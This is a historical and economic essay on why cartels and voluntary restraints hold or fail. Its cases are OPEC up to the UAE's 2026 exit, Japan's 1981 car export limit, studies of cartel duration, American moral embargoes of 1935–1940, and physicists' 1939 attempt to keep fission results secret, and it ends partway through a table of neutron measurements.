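### Oil and the member that cut most

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) began in 1960 with Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela. In October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, its Arab members cut output and stopped shipments to the United States. The official price of a barrel of Saudi crude rose from about $3 to $11.65 by January 1974. The Iranian revolution set off a second shock in 1979, and the price reached $34 in 1981. In both shocks, OPEC members set a price without output quotas, and frightened buyers paid it.

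At $34 a barrel, it made sense to drill in the North Sea, in Alaska and off Mexico, and to burn less oil. Power stations went back to coal or turned to gas and nuclear power, and drivers bought smaller cars. The table gives approximate crude output in millions of barrels a day.

| Year | World | OPEC | Saudi Arabia | OPEC's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 56 | 31 | 7.6 | 55% |
| 1979 | 63 | 31 | 9.5 | 49% |
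| 1985 | 54 | 16 | 3.4 | 30% |
| 1986 | 56 | 18 | 4.9 | 32% |

Between 1979 and 1985 OPEC lost sales of 15 million barrels a day. About 6 million of that went to producers outside the group. The other 9 million was oil the world had stopped using, so customers who found substitutes hurt OPEC more than rival drillers did.

OPEC adopted quotas in March 1982, with a ceiling of 18 million barrels a day, and lowered the ceiling twice in the next three years. Several members pumped more than their share or gave buyers secret discounts. Saudi Arabia became the swing producer, cutting its own output to keep the total on target. By the summer of 1985 it was producing under 2.5 million barrels a day, a quarter of its 1980 level, and its yearly oil income had fallen from more than $100 billion to about $26 billion.

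In autumn 1985 Saudi Arabia stopped cutting its output to support the price and began selling oil on netback terms, under which a refiner pays what the petrol and heating oil made from the crude sell for, minus the cost of refining and transport. These terms protected refiners from losses, so they bought. Other exporters matched the offer, and the price of a barrel fell from about $28 at the end of 1985 to around $10 the following summer. In December 1986 OPEC's members agreed on new quotas and a price of $18.

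This only partly fits the punishment that the theory calls for. The cheats suffered and everyone then went back to quotas, but Saudi Arabia earned less in 1986 than in 1985 despite selling more oil, and the restored quotas did not hold for long. Its announced aim of securing a fair share of the market was also directed at Britain and Norway, which had never agreed to quotas. Cheating determined which member bore the cuts, but it did not cause the loss of 15 million barrels a day, and perfect discipline inside OPEC would not have reversed that loss.

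The pattern returned with American shale oil. In 2016 OPEC joined with Russia and other exporters in a larger group, OPEC+, which then produced about 53 percent of the world's crude. The National (2026) puts the share at 46 percent ten years later, and American output has grown by more than 8 million barrels a day since 2015. Some members have openly broken their quotas. In 2025 Kazakhstan, where Western companies had recently enlarged the Tengiz field, produced about 1.8 million barrels a day against a quota of roughly 1.5 million. Saudi Arabia and seven partners had planned to take 18 months to restore 2.2 million barrels a day of production they had cut, but they did it in six. Many traders saw the faster increase as a milder version of 1985, meant to warn Kazakhstan and Iraq.

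Qatar left OPEC in 2019, Ecuador in 2020 and Angola in 2024, according to Enerdata (2026), an energy research firm. All three were small producers. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) had OPEC's third-largest capacity, about 4.2 million barrels a day, but produced only 3.4 million in 2025, according to *UAE's exit from OPEC+ reduced the group's share of crude oil production* (2026), an analysis by the EIA, the American government's energy statistics agency. The UAE had spent $150 billion on expansion and wanted a higher quota to match. On 28 April 2026 it announced that it would leave on 1 May. Without it, OPEC's share of world output in 2025 would have been 31 percent instead of 35.

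The UAE announced its exit two months into a war that had effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, the route by which most Gulf oil reaches the sea. The war raised the price of oil and weakened the usual punishment, a price war, which requires spare oil that can get to buyers. Saudi Arabia and the UAE were the only Gulf members with pipelines that avoid the strait, so most of the UAE's neighbours could not get their oil out. The war probably affected the timing of the exit more than the decision to leave, because the quarrel over the quota was older than the war. An analyst quoted by Connor (2026), in *UAE quits OPEC in shock move amid energy turmoil*, said the exit was no surprise because the UAE had disagreed with OPEC policy for some time.

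In September 2026 the UAE pumped 3.9 million barrels a day, 470,000 more than its old quota would have allowed, according to OPEC figures reported by Reuters and cited in EconoTimes' *UAE September Crude Output Topped Hypothetical OPEC+ Quota by 470,000 Bpd* (2026). At $100 a barrel, about the price that autumn, the extra oil was worth $47 million a day. The state oil company disputed the report but gave no numbers of its own, and the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated output at 4.4 million. Analysts disagree about how much the UAE's exit from OPEC contributed to the increase. One at Energy Aspects gave more credit to the country's willingness to take risks and restart its exports early. The IEA expects output above 5 million barrels a day in 2027, according to Zawya's *UAE's post‑OPEC expansion push to lift oil output above 5mln bpd*.

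Iraq may be the next to leave. OPEC+ had meant to base its 2027 quotas on a review of what each member can produce. The review put Iraq's capacity at 4.9 million barrels a day, above its current target of 4.4 million, but Iraq says 4.9 million is too low. Kazakhstan has the same complaint. Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler (2026), in *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge*, report that the group met on 29 November 2026 and put off the decision until as late as June. They add that the group, unusually, published no quotas for the new year, although delegates said the existing ones would hold for the first quarter. Johnston (2026), in *OPEC Takes An Indefinite Breather*, considers the figure Iraq wants unreasonably high. The members are disagreeing openly about what a fair share is, rather than cheating in secret.

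### Japan's car limit

The oil shock of 1979 also led American drivers to buy small Japanese cars. Japan's share of the American market rose from about 12 percent in 1978 to more than 20 percent in 1980, and Detroit's car makers lost over $4 billion that year. The US International Trade Commission found that imports were not the main cause of the industry's trouble, which left the president without an easy legal way to impose a quota. Senators prepared a bill to set one anyway, at 1.6 million cars a year. On 1 May 1981 the Japanese government announced that it would limit exports to 1.68 million a year, about 8 percent fewer than in 1980.

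The trade ministry in Tokyo divided the total among the makers, largely by past sales, which protected each firm's position and meant the makers did not have to bargain with one another. The limit also proved profitable for them. If the makers had earned $500 on each of the 1.82 million cars they sent in 1980, their profit would have been $910 million. Selling 1.68 million cars, they would have needed to earn $542 on each, or $42 more, to make the same profit. Buyers were queuing, so prices rose by far more than $42, and estimates of the increase by 1984 commonly start at about $1,000 a car. Because the limit applied to the number of cars and not their value, the makers sent larger and better-equipped models. Honda, Toyota and Nissan all launched luxury brands in America by the end of the 1980s.

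The limit did not cause all of this. Americans bought so few cars in the recession of 1981 and 1982 that the limit probably cost the Japanese makers little at first. It mattered more during the recovery.

Each government also had its own reason to keep the arrangement. Washington got fewer imports without passing a quota that would have broken its trade commitments, and Tokyo kept Congress from imposing something worse. In May 1981 the US attorney general wrote that a limit ordered by the Japanese government should not expose the carmakers to prosecution under antitrust law, which the newspaper publishers had feared in 1933. In March 1985 President Reagan said he would not ask for another extension, but Japan kept the limit and raised it to 2.3 million cars. It lasted until 1994, though from 1987 exports fell short of it.

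Outsiders did gain, because Japanese makers had moved up the price range and left room at the bottom. In 1986 the Korean company Hyundai entered the US market with the Excel, priced at $4,995. It sold almost 169,000 in its first year and about 264,000 in the second, in a market of around 10 million cars. The yen's rise from about 240 to the dollar in September 1985 to under 160 a year later also helped Hyundai. Korean cars still took only a few percent of the market, in the segment where Japanese makers earned least.

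The Japanese makers also got around their own export limit by building cars in America. Honda opened a plant in Ohio in 1982, Nissan and Toyota followed, and by 1990 Japanese-owned factories there were making more than a million cars a year. Rubber planters and oil states could not have done this. The limit was meant to keep Congress from acting, not to keep prices up, so Hyundai's sales did not undermine it.

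### What studies of many cartels find

Economists have enough records of private cartels to measure how long they last. Levenstein and Suslow drew on large samples compiled by others and 19 detailed case studies covering 50 episodes. They left out state-run cartels such as OPEC because governments pursue political influence and economic stability as well as profit. Their results apply to oil and cars only by analogy, though some of the samples include the rubber scheme.

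Average cartel duration in the large samples ranged from 3.7 to 10 years, but individual cartels varied widely. Among 42 international cartels that authorities prosecuted in the 1990s, many lasted a single year, about twice as many lasted four to six, and a few lasted 20. In the case studies, the mean duration was 14 years but the median was six, because the mean includes a diamond cartel that lasted a century. An aluminium phosphide cartel lasted only from January to November 1990 because one large producer would not cooperate.

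These numbers depend heavily on how cartels are counted. Suslow's sample of cartels between the wars gives 3.7 years for the 28 that ended before the Second World War could interrupt them, and 8.3 years for the whole sample. Some cartels collapse and re-form, and researchers must decide whether to count them as one cartel or several. Many samples include only cartels that prosecutors caught, and nobody knows how these compare with the ones they missed. Zhou's *Evaluating Leniency* gives an average of eight years for a later sample of cartels from the 1990s. *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide*, a 2011 note, gives a rule of thumb of five to eight years but warns that some of the data behind it are old. For comparison, Levenstein and Suslow report that more than 60 percent of new American firms close within five years.

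The reported causes of cartel collapse differ from sample to sample. Levenstein and Suslow compared four samples, two by Eckbo and one each by Griffin and Suslow, with their own case studies. A cartel can collapse for more than one reason, and the table leaves out wars and prosecutions.

| Sample | Cartels | Average life in years | Cheating or disagreement | Entry or substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
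| Eckbo, first sample | 23 | 3.8 | 44% | 26% |
| Eckbo, second sample | 29 | 4.6 | 59% | 41% |
| Griffin | 54 | 7.3 | 33% | 33% |
| Suslow | 71 | 3.7 | 24% | 15% |
| Case studies | 50 episodes | 14 | under 10% cheating, about 25% bargaining | just over a third, entry alone |

The first four rows count cheating together with open disagreement over shares, which makes cheating look like the main danger. The case studies separate the two, and only three of the 50 episodes ended because of cheating. About a quarter ended because members could not agree on new terms, and entry by outsiders ended more than any other cause. The case studies are the better guide here because someone read the cartel's papers before assigning a cause, although historians tend to choose cartels with eventful histories.

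This supports what the repeated-game model implies about outsiders, as does a finding from three of the samples that cartels last longer when they control more of their market. The 1934 rubber agreement, which included nearly every producer, is an extreme case. The model is less useful for explaining bargaining, because its members are equal and never have to argue about shares. The UAE left OPEC over its share, and Iraq is threatening to do the same.

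The model also predicts that an agreement gets harder to keep as members are added. The evidence is mixed, and two American studies found the opposite. In one of them, 52 percent of price-fixing conspiracies with ten or fewer firms lasted at least six years, compared with 64 percent of the larger ones. Levenstein and Suslow point to trade associations, which collected figures and monitored members for large groups. A thesis by Havell found that cartels were less likely to break down when more firms joined and left, and that these were mostly small firms in large cartels. A cartel may therefore survive the loss of a small member, such as Ecuador, more easily than the loss of a large one, such as the UAE.

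The evidence on swings in demand doesn't clearly favor any of the rival theories. In the case studies, ordinary business cycles hardly mattered, and only the international steel cartel plainly collapsed after a visible fall in demand. Among American export cartels, which were legal, Dick found more breakdowns in downturns that firms could foresee and no effect from unexpected swings. That fits Haltiwanger and Harrington's account of falling demand better than Green and Porter's. Suslow, however, found that unexpected swings shortened the lives of cartels between the wars. Webb found that downturns did no harm to German cartels before 1914, but that recoveries made the more successful firms impatient with their limits, much as Rotemberg and Saloner would expect.

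A study of Japanese export cartels found that they tended to be shorter-lived when growth was faster, although in the simple model lasting growth is harmless. A likely reason is that growing markets attract new producers. Rubber in the 1920s was an example, since car ownership rose throughout the Dutch growers' expansion.

Theory and evidence differ most on punishment. The cartels that lasted mostly relied on measures such as joint sales offices, shared accounts and payments from firms that had sold too much to firms that had sold too little, rather than on threats of price wars. In the citric acid cartel of the 1990s, members that exceeded their quotas had to buy from those that had fallen short. Levenstein and Suslow's *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), a statistical study of the risk of cartel breakdown, finds that cartels with a plan for handling swings in demand were significantly less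 likely to break up, while cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to. Some of the link between retaliation and breakup must run the other way, since a cartel already in trouble has more cheats to punish.

The same paper found that market interest rates did not affect how long cartels lasted, but changes in individual firms' discount rates, which reflect how much weight they put on the future, did. This is what one would expect if the danger comes from a particular member running short of money and patience, as Saudi Arabia did in 1985.

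## American moral embargoes on war supplies, 1935 to 1940

The American government asked companies not to export certain goods to Italy in 1935, Spain in 1936 and Japan in 1938. It had no legal power to stop these exports, so the requests were weaker than the Japanese government's instruction to its car makers to hold back. Newspapers and officials called this a moral embargo. Exporters largely ignored the appeal on Italy. The one on Spain lasted less than five months, until a single dealer refused to comply. Aircraft makers complied with the one on Japan for two years.

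The appeals filled gaps in the Neutrality Act of August 1935. Many Americans believed that arms makers had helped draw the country into the First World War, and a Senate committee under Gerald Nye was investigating the industry. The act banned the export of arms, ammunition and "implements of war" to nations the president had proclaimed to be at war. It also required arms exporters to register with the State Department and get a licence for their shipments. But the ban applied only to wars between nations. Congress also declined to let the president ban exports of raw materials, according to *The United States and the Spanish Civil War*, a 1937 editorial in the American Journal of International Law.

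### Oil and scrap for Italy

Italy invaded Ethiopia on 3 October 1935. Two days later President Roosevelt banned arms sales to both countries and warned that Americans who did any other business with them did so "at their own risk". On 30 October he said that he did not believe Americans wanted "abnormally increased profits" from supplies that would prolong the war.

Exporters kept selling. *Warning Ignored* (1935), a report in New Zealand's Evening Post, cited the US Commerce Department's finding that ports on the Gulf of Mexico were busier than they had been for years, mainly with petroleum and cotton. Petroleum shipments to Italy in August and September had risen by 600 percent over the same months of an earlier year. Roosevelt did not give his warning until October, so this increase is little evidence of how exporters responded to it. It suggests that Italy was stocking up before the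 invasion, which fits the American ambassador's account that Italian tank and truck factories had been working day and night since February.

Cordell Hull, the secretary of state, gave better evidence that sales kept rising. On 15 November he said that "a considerably increased amount" of oil, copper, trucks, tractors, scrap iron and scrap steel was leaving for war purposes, contrary to government policy, in a statement reprinted by the online archive ibiblio. A week later Hull said he wanted to keep these exports at their normal peacetime value, according to Papers Past's *American Trade With Italy*. He had no way to do this. The Commerce Department could only count the goods after they had left and pass its reports to the State Department.

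The Italian ambassador, Augusto Rosso, protested to Hull on 22 November that limiting this trade would hurt only Italy, breach a treaty of 1871 and count as an "unfriendly act", according to ibiblio's *Italian Conquest of Ethiopia*, part of an official State Department history. The protest is weak evidence that sales fell, because Italy had reason to complain even if the appeal was failing.

When Congress renewed the Neutrality Act in February 1936, it again left out raw materials, and Roosevelt could only repeat that Americans had a "high moral duty" to keep such exports near peacetime levels. The League of Nations had imposed sanctions on Italy but never extended them to oil, partly because its members expected American companies to take the business. Italian troops entered the Ethiopian capital on 5 May, and Roosevelt withdrew the appeal on 20 June.

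### Robert Cuse and the Mar Cantábrico

In July 1936 Spanish generals rebelled against the Republic's elected government. The Neutrality Act did not cover civil wars, so American companies could legally arm either side. When one aircraft maker asked about selling planes to Spain, the acting secretary of state, William Phillips, replied that the sale "would not follow the spirit of the Government's policy". *Statement by the Department of State, August 22, 1936* (1936) published the letter without naming the company. *The First Months of the Spanish Civil War in the United States* (Merino Morales, 2017) identifies the company as the Glenn L. Martin Company.

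Phillips passed the same advice to other firms by letter, by telephone and in person. Joseph Green, who ran the department's Office of Arms and Munitions Control, had opposed the appeal because he thought it would weaken the American position if a friendly government in Latin America faced a revolt and asked for help. But he was good at making it work. Time's *The Cabinet Vimalert Affair* reported that Green would "either wheedle or scare" applicants into dropping their requests. The State Department told its embassies that, until late December, every exporter who asked had backed off.

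Few buyers who could pay had tested the appeal by then, because the Republic had trouble getting money to its agents. *La conexión mexicana* (Lezamiz, 2015) describes how Spanish agents in Mexico negotiated that autumn with an American gangster to buy 50 armed aircraft and other weapons for almost $6 million. The money never arrived, and the seller walked away. Not every firm held back. In November the Bellanca Aircraft Corporation contracted to build 20 planes for a buyer who was paying with the Spanish embassy's money, according to the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in France (Wilson)*. Time reported that most arms dealers agreed small illegal shipments had been getting out all along.

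Robert Cuse, a Latvian immigrant in Jersey City, ran Vimalert, which rebuilt and sold second-hand aircraft, some of them to the Soviet Union's trading agency. On 24 December he asked for licences to ship aircraft and engines worth $2,777,000 to Bilbao, a port the Republic held. Green's usual pressure did not work on him. The law allowed the State Department to refuse a licence only if the export would break a law or a treaty, so the department granted the licences on 28 December. The order consisted of 18 used civilian planes, 411 engines and enough parts to make 150 more. The US Army had sold off the engines as unfit for service. Envious rivals thought Cuse had paid junk prices and would make between $1.5 million and $2 million, more than half the sale price.

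Roosevelt called the shipment "a thoroughly unpatriotic act" and promised to ask Congress for a law against it. That promise gave every other exporter a reason to ship at once, since a firm that expects a ban has no future trade to protect. Merino Morales writes that many companies now accepted the Republic's orders. On 5 January the State Department announced that it had been obliged to license a second exporter, Richard Dineley, to ship $4.5 million of war goods. This brought the exports it had approved in eight days to $7.3 million, despite its efforts to prevent the trade.

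The department had told its embassies that none of the planes and engines would leave for two months because they needed so much work, but Cuse got his first cargo out in nine days. Sea History's *The Ship That Ran Against Congress* (1978) describes mechanics taking planes apart in a hangar at what is now LaGuardia Airport while carpenters built crates to fit the wings. Barges carried the crates to a pier in Brooklyn, where the Spanish freighter *Mar Cantábrico* was loading.

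On 6 January 1937 Roosevelt asked Congress for the ban, and the Senate passed it the same day without a vote against. The captain of the *Mar Cantábrico* left the pier at 1:47 p.m., before the House of Representatives had voted, with eight of the 18 planes and one engine aboard. A Coast Guard cutter followed, waiting for word from Washington that it could stop the ship. While the ship sailed down the bay, the House tried to approve the ban by unanimous consent, but John Bernard of Minnesota, on his second day as a member, objected. He said later that he wanted to make a gesture towards a friendly democracy.

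The cutter did stop the ship, but over an unrelated lawsuit. Two American airmen who had fought for the Republic were claiming back pay from Spain's air minister, and a court had ordered the seizure of any goods on board that belonged to him. The Coast Guard found nothing addressed to the minister and let the ship go after half an hour, according to Time's *The Congress Neutrality War* (1937). The ship had left American waters by about 4:15. The House then passed the ban by 406 votes to 1.

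The captain did not need to hurry, because the Senate had adjourned without authorising the vice-president to sign the resolution, and it became law only at 12:30 p.m. on 8 January. Cuse had shipped about $720,000 of goods, roughly a quarter of his order. Dineley had 15 planes ready to fly to Mexico, but bad weather grounded the Spanish diplomat who was coming to sign for them. The law cancelled both men's licences and also applied to Bellanca, which had not yet built any of its 20 planes. The *Mar Cantábrico* loaded old Mexican weapons at Veracruz and sailed for Spain, where the rebels' navy captured it in March.

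Cuse had never accepted the appeal, so strictly he was an outsider rather than a defector. Transradio, the outsider in the press-radio truce, took more than a year of winning customers to break up that agreement, while Cuse ended the Spanish appeal in 11 days. Other dealers were already copying him and would probably have finished it off if Congress had not passed a law first.

The law hurt Cuse's customer, the Spanish Republic, more than the appeal had. In November, according to Merino Morales, Roosevelt had told the Spanish ambassador that his position on arms sales might change if the Republic could hold out until spring. He could have dropped a voluntary appeal with a press statement, as he had dropped the Italian one, but the legal ban stayed in force until the Republic had lost the war in 1939, while Germany and Italy kept arming the rebels.

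Congress had not restricted oil or scrap exports during the seven months of fighting in Ethiopia, though the shipments of each to Italy were far larger than Cuse's shipments to Spain. Cuse was probably an easier target because he was one man in a trade the public already despised. Petroleum and cotton supported whole states, so voting against those exports would have done members of Congress much more political harm than voting against a dealer in used aircraft.

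### Aircraft for Japan

Japan invaded China in July 1937 without declaring war, and Roosevelt did not apply the Neutrality Act, so American firms could sell planes to both countries. Japan bought about $9 million worth of American planes in the first half of 1938, according to the Otago Daily Times' *American Munitions* (1939). On 11 June, after Japanese air raids on Canton, Hull condemned the bombing of civilians and the sale of planes that encouraged it. Orders seemed about to rise sharply at the time. Hull told his embassy in Tokyo that Japanese purchases had been rising for weeks and that buyers had just approached one American company for an exceptionally large number of bombers (*The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*).

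On 1 July Green wrote to 148 people and companies that made or exported aircraft and parts. The letter, Green (1938), named no country but said that the department would issue licences only "with great regret" for planes, engines, parts or bombs going to countries that were bombing civilians. Firms that could not get out of an existing contract should tell the department its terms before shipping. This escape clause was narrow because it covered only existing contracts and would lapse as firms completed them.

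Nearly all the companies complied. In January 1939 The Spectator (1939), a British magazine, reported that American makers had exported practically no planes for six months, meaning to Japan, since sales elsewhere continued. They did this even though customers might sue some of them for breach of contract. That month the State Department named United Aircraft, the parent company of the engine maker Pratt & Whitney, as the "one outstanding exception". About a week later, on 19 January, the company promised to "henceforth fully comply", according to the Poverty Bay Herald's *Neutrality Pledge* (1939). *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Chief of the Division of Controls (Green)* records that Green told a Chinese diplomat that makers had stopped selling planes to Japan but had recently shipped some there under contracts signed before June 1938.

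On 2 December 1939, two days after the Soviet Union attacked Finland, Roosevelt's *Statement Discouraging the Sale of Airplanes to Belligerents Who Bomb Civilians* (1939) extended the moral embargo to materials essential to making aircraft. Later that month the State Department added plans, plants and technical information for producing aviation fuel. Universal Oil Products, which sold refining technology, stopped work on a provisional deal with the Japan Gasoline Company, although the department had earlier said it did not object.

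The best evidence that the appeal worked is a complaint from the Japanese ambassador in January 1940. He wrote that it had become "virtually impossible" for Japanese firms to import American planes or parts, and that the effect was much like that of a legal embargo. In his reply, which the State Department printed as *The Secretary of State to the Japanese Ambassador (Horinouchi)*, Hull insisted that he had only invited exporters "voluntarily to cooperate". He also gave a new reason for the policy, saying that the United States needed to conserve some of these goods and processes for its own defence.

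The Export Control Act of July 1940 let the president restrict exports of military equipment, materials and tools in the interest of national defence. Roosevelt immediately used it to require licences for aircraft parts, chemicals and minerals. France had just fallen to Germany, and the government wanted to control far more exports than it could by asking companies to hold back. No company had provoked the law by defying a moral embargo.

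### Why aircraft makers held back

The repeated-game model, in which companies hold back for fear that the others will stop doing so, cannot explain why the Japanese appeal held. If 148 members value a pound next period at 90 pence today, their agreement holds only if the market at stake is worth no more than 9/147, or about 6 percent, of normal trade. If the model also gives a defector a private cost, then for the agreement to hold, each company would have to expect a breach to cost it about 93 percent of what the whole market earned in a normal period.

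The American government could impose a cost that large because it was the aircraft makers' biggest customer. On 12 January 1939 Roosevelt asked Congress for $300 million for Army aircraft, more than 30 times what Japan had spent in the first half of 1938. United Aircraft made its promise a week later. The State Department had just criticised the company in public, so the timing doesn't prove that Army orders were the reason. But a firm hoping for a share of that money had little to gain from quarrelling with the government over sales to Japan.

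Military officials did use their influence in a similar case. When the Soviet Union tried to buy planes in late 1939, Green suggested that Louis Johnson, the assistant secretary of war, quietly talk the manufacturers out of it. Johnson replied that he had already done so. That December a Navy inspector at the Wright Aeronautical factory, acting on orders, had 15 Soviet engineers withdrawn from the plant. The State Department attributed the withdrawal to the armed forces' control over foreign visitors, not to the moral embargo, but few companies would ignore a request from a customer that had inspectors in their factories. Cuse bought the Army's cast-offs and sold them abroad. He sold nothing to the Army, so Green had nothing to threaten him with.

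Licensing also mattered, because anyone selling a plane had to apply to Green's office first. That gave him a chance to argue against the sale before the goods moved, and it made secret breaches difficult. In the Spanish case, he learned of Cuse's order through the licence application, before any crates left the airport. By contrast, oil and scrap dealers needed no licence in 1935, and there were too many of them to telephone.

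Publicity worked only on companies with a reputation to protect. United Aircraft gave in about a week after the State Department named it. Roosevelt denounced Cuse, but Cuse avoided reporters and issued a statement saying, correctly, that he had obeyed the law. In 1935 Hull had named the goods going to Italy but not the companies selling them, so no exporter had to defend its sales.

The wars also raised prices by different amounts. Most European governments had agreed not to arm either side in Spain, so the Republic paid exorbitant prices almost everywhere, and a dealer in worn-out engines could hope to keep more than half of $2.8 million. American aircraft makers had other customers by 1939, including Britain and France, so losing a Japanese order cost them much less.

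The government also asked for less in 1938 than it had in 1935. The aircraft appeal never covered oil or scrap iron, and Japan went on buying both from the United States throughout the appeal's two years. To extend the appeal to them, the government would have had to persuade the same kinds of sellers who had gone on supplying Italy. Roosevelt cut off Japan's oil only in the summer of 1941, and by then he had the legal authority to do it.

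## The attempt to keep nuclear fission research secret, 1939 and 1940

The aircraft makers stopped selling planes to Japan at their government's request. In early 1939 a few physicists in New York sought a similar restraint without government backing. They asked colleagues in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark to stop publishing certain results about uranium, because they feared Germany would use the results to build a bomb. The attempt failed in April, but a second one in the summer of 1940 succeeded. Several of the same people took part in both.

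### Why one number mattered

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, found that a uranium nucleus can split in two when a neutron, an uncharged particle, hits it. *The atomic bomb* (2026), a history of the weapon, puts the energy from each split, or fission, at nearly a hundred million times what a molecule of paper gives off when it burns. But a nucleus is so small that one fission still releases very little energy, and a physicist who had to supply a neutron for every fission would never get useful power. Uranium could become a fuel or an explosive only if each fission released neutrons that went on to split other nuclei.

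Suppose each fission releases 2.5 neutrons and every one of them splits another nucleus. In this chain reaction, one fission leads to 2.5, then about 6, then about 16, and after 60 rounds roughly 7.5 × 10²³, the number of atoms in 300 grams of uranium. In practice, many neutrons escape from the uranium, and many others enter nuclei that do not split. If ν is the number of neutrons per fission and f is the share of them that cause another fission, the reaction grows only when ν × f is more than 1. If ν is 2, more than half of the neutrons must cause another fission. If ν were 1 or less, a growing chain reaction would be impossible. Physicists could therefore use ν to judge both whether a bomb was conceivable and how hard it would be to get a reaction going.

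### Szilard's proposal

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933, before anyone knew which element might sustain one. *Scientists with a secret*, by the historian Spencer Weart, describes how Szilard patented the idea in Britain and persuaded the government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. Leading British physicists suspected that he wanted the patent for the money. They also thought his chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the methods he then had in mind. By December 1938 he had given up and asked the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. Weeks later he heard about fission and cancelled the request.

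Szilard was then living in New York without a job. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, had just fled Fascist Italy. Szilard asked a colleague, Isidor Rabi, to tell Fermi that fission work ought to stay secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled going with Rabi to ask why. Fermi said a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent was not remote if it meant they might die of it. Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but that Fermi meant playing down the danger while he meant assuming the worst.

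On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, later known as Joliot-Curie, whose Paris laboratory was likely to try the same experiments. Szilard warned that a chain reaction might lead to "extremely dangerous" bombs, and promised to cable if the Americans agreed on any steps. On 4 February Fermi wrote to Joliot that he too was working on fission, but did not mention secrecy. Szilard sent nothing more for eight weeks. Lew Kowarski, one of Joliot's two collaborators, recalled that the French assumed the Americans had dropped the idea of secrecy. On 18 March Joliot, Kowarski and Hans von Halban announced in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons, without yet giving the number.

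The Columbia physicists already knew that fission releases neutrons. Szilard had borrowed $2,000 to rent a gram of radium for the experiment, and on the afternoon of 3 March he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons. Fermi's group found them by a different method. They estimated about two neutrons per fission, and on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia, both groups sent papers to the American journal *Physical Review*. A few days later Szilard and another Hungarian, Edward Teller, argued for holding the papers back. Fermi disagreed but said he would accept the majority's decision, and asked the journal to wait. Madeline Mitchell, who managed its publications, moved Szilard's paper from the 1 April issue to the 15 April issue.

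When news of the French paper reached Fermi and Szilard, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission released. He also thought the Americans could force Joliot to join, because if they kept quiet and he didn't, they would know his results and he would not know theirs. Cartels also rely on punishment to keep members in line, but here the punishment was the loss of information. It would have been a weak threat, since the French were at least as far along as Columbia and could make the measurements themselves. Fermi was not convinced, and they left the decision to George Pegram, the head of the physics department.

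While Pegram thought it over, Szilard's friends went ahead. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré, cabled his close friend Halban in Paris and the British physicist Patrick Blackett. He suggested that physicists keep sending papers to journals, but that the journals delay printing them until everyone was sure that no harm would follow. Laboratories that joined would circulate their results in manuscript. The date on which a journal received a paper would still show who had made the discovery first, so scientists would have kept much of the credit, which is most of what they gain from publishing.

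Many people agreed. Blackett and John Cockcroft promised British support, and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to hold back future papers, and Maurice Goldhaber at the University of Illinois joined. John Tate, the editor of *Physical Review*, offered a way to reach anyone else who submitted work on the subject. Niels Bohr, visiting from Copenhagen, doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion. He also doubted that physicists could keep an important result from military experts, but he drafted a letter asking his institute to wait.

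### The French refusal

Joliot's team replied around 5 April that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". They had just learned that Science Service, an American news agency, had told the press about the Carnegie group's neutrons on 24 February. Szilard cabled back that those neutrons were a harmless side effect, given off by fission fragments some seconds after fission, and that the Carnegie group had promised to cooperate. He asked whether the French would delay their papers or thought everyone should publish everything. Joliot answered that he had studied the question and "my opinion is to publish now".

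Weart reconstructed from later recollections why the French did not agree to delay publication. Joliot believed in the open fellowship of scientists. The French thought that nuclear power was much closer than a bomb, and that the money to develop it would be harder to raise if someone else published first. The request seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of Columbia's physics department, and the French might have taken it more seriously from Fermi or Bohr. They also doubted that manuscripts passing around four countries would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union. Science Service had wrongly reported in March that their first paper merely confirmed the Carnegie result, which must have made them less willing to wait. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's official account of 1945, gives a narrower reason, that *Physical Review* had printed a letter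 before all the Americans joined the agreement.

In a letter of 19 April, Joliot told Szilard that he accepted an agreement in principle, but that it would be effective only if it covered every laboratory able to work on the question. This was a strong point, because one published paper could give a result away to everyone, whereas a planter who cheated on a rubber quota took only a small part of the market. If eight laboratories can make a measurement and each is 90 percent likely to keep quiet, the chance that all eight do is 0.9⁸, or 43 percent. Joliot had never joined the scheme, so he broke no promise, but he was one of the few people whose refusal was enough to end it.

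Confusion at Columbia also helped end the secrecy. Pegram did not know how many people had already agreed to it. Rabi had found Goldhaber, in Illinois, well informed about the Columbia results and concluded that the secret was out. Szilard, who had told Goldhaber himself and pledged him to secrecy, learned of this later. Pegram decided that Columbia should publish, and *Instantaneous Emission of Fast Neutrons in the Interaction of Slow Neutrons* (Szilard and Zinn, 1939) appeared on 15 April beside the paper from Fermi's group.

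### The number, and what Germany did with it

The French sent their figure to *Nature* on 7 April, and it appeared on 22 April. *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data* (2021), a review of the measurements behind the bomb, lists the early values. The last column below is 1 divided by ν, the share of neutrons that must cause another fission for the reaction to keep going.

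| Measurement | Neutrons per fission | Share that must cause another fission |
|---|---|---|
| Paris group | 3.5 ± 0.7 | 29% |
| Zinn and Szilard | 2.3 | 43% |
| Anderson and Fermi | 2.2 | 45% |
| Later value | about 2.5 | 40% |

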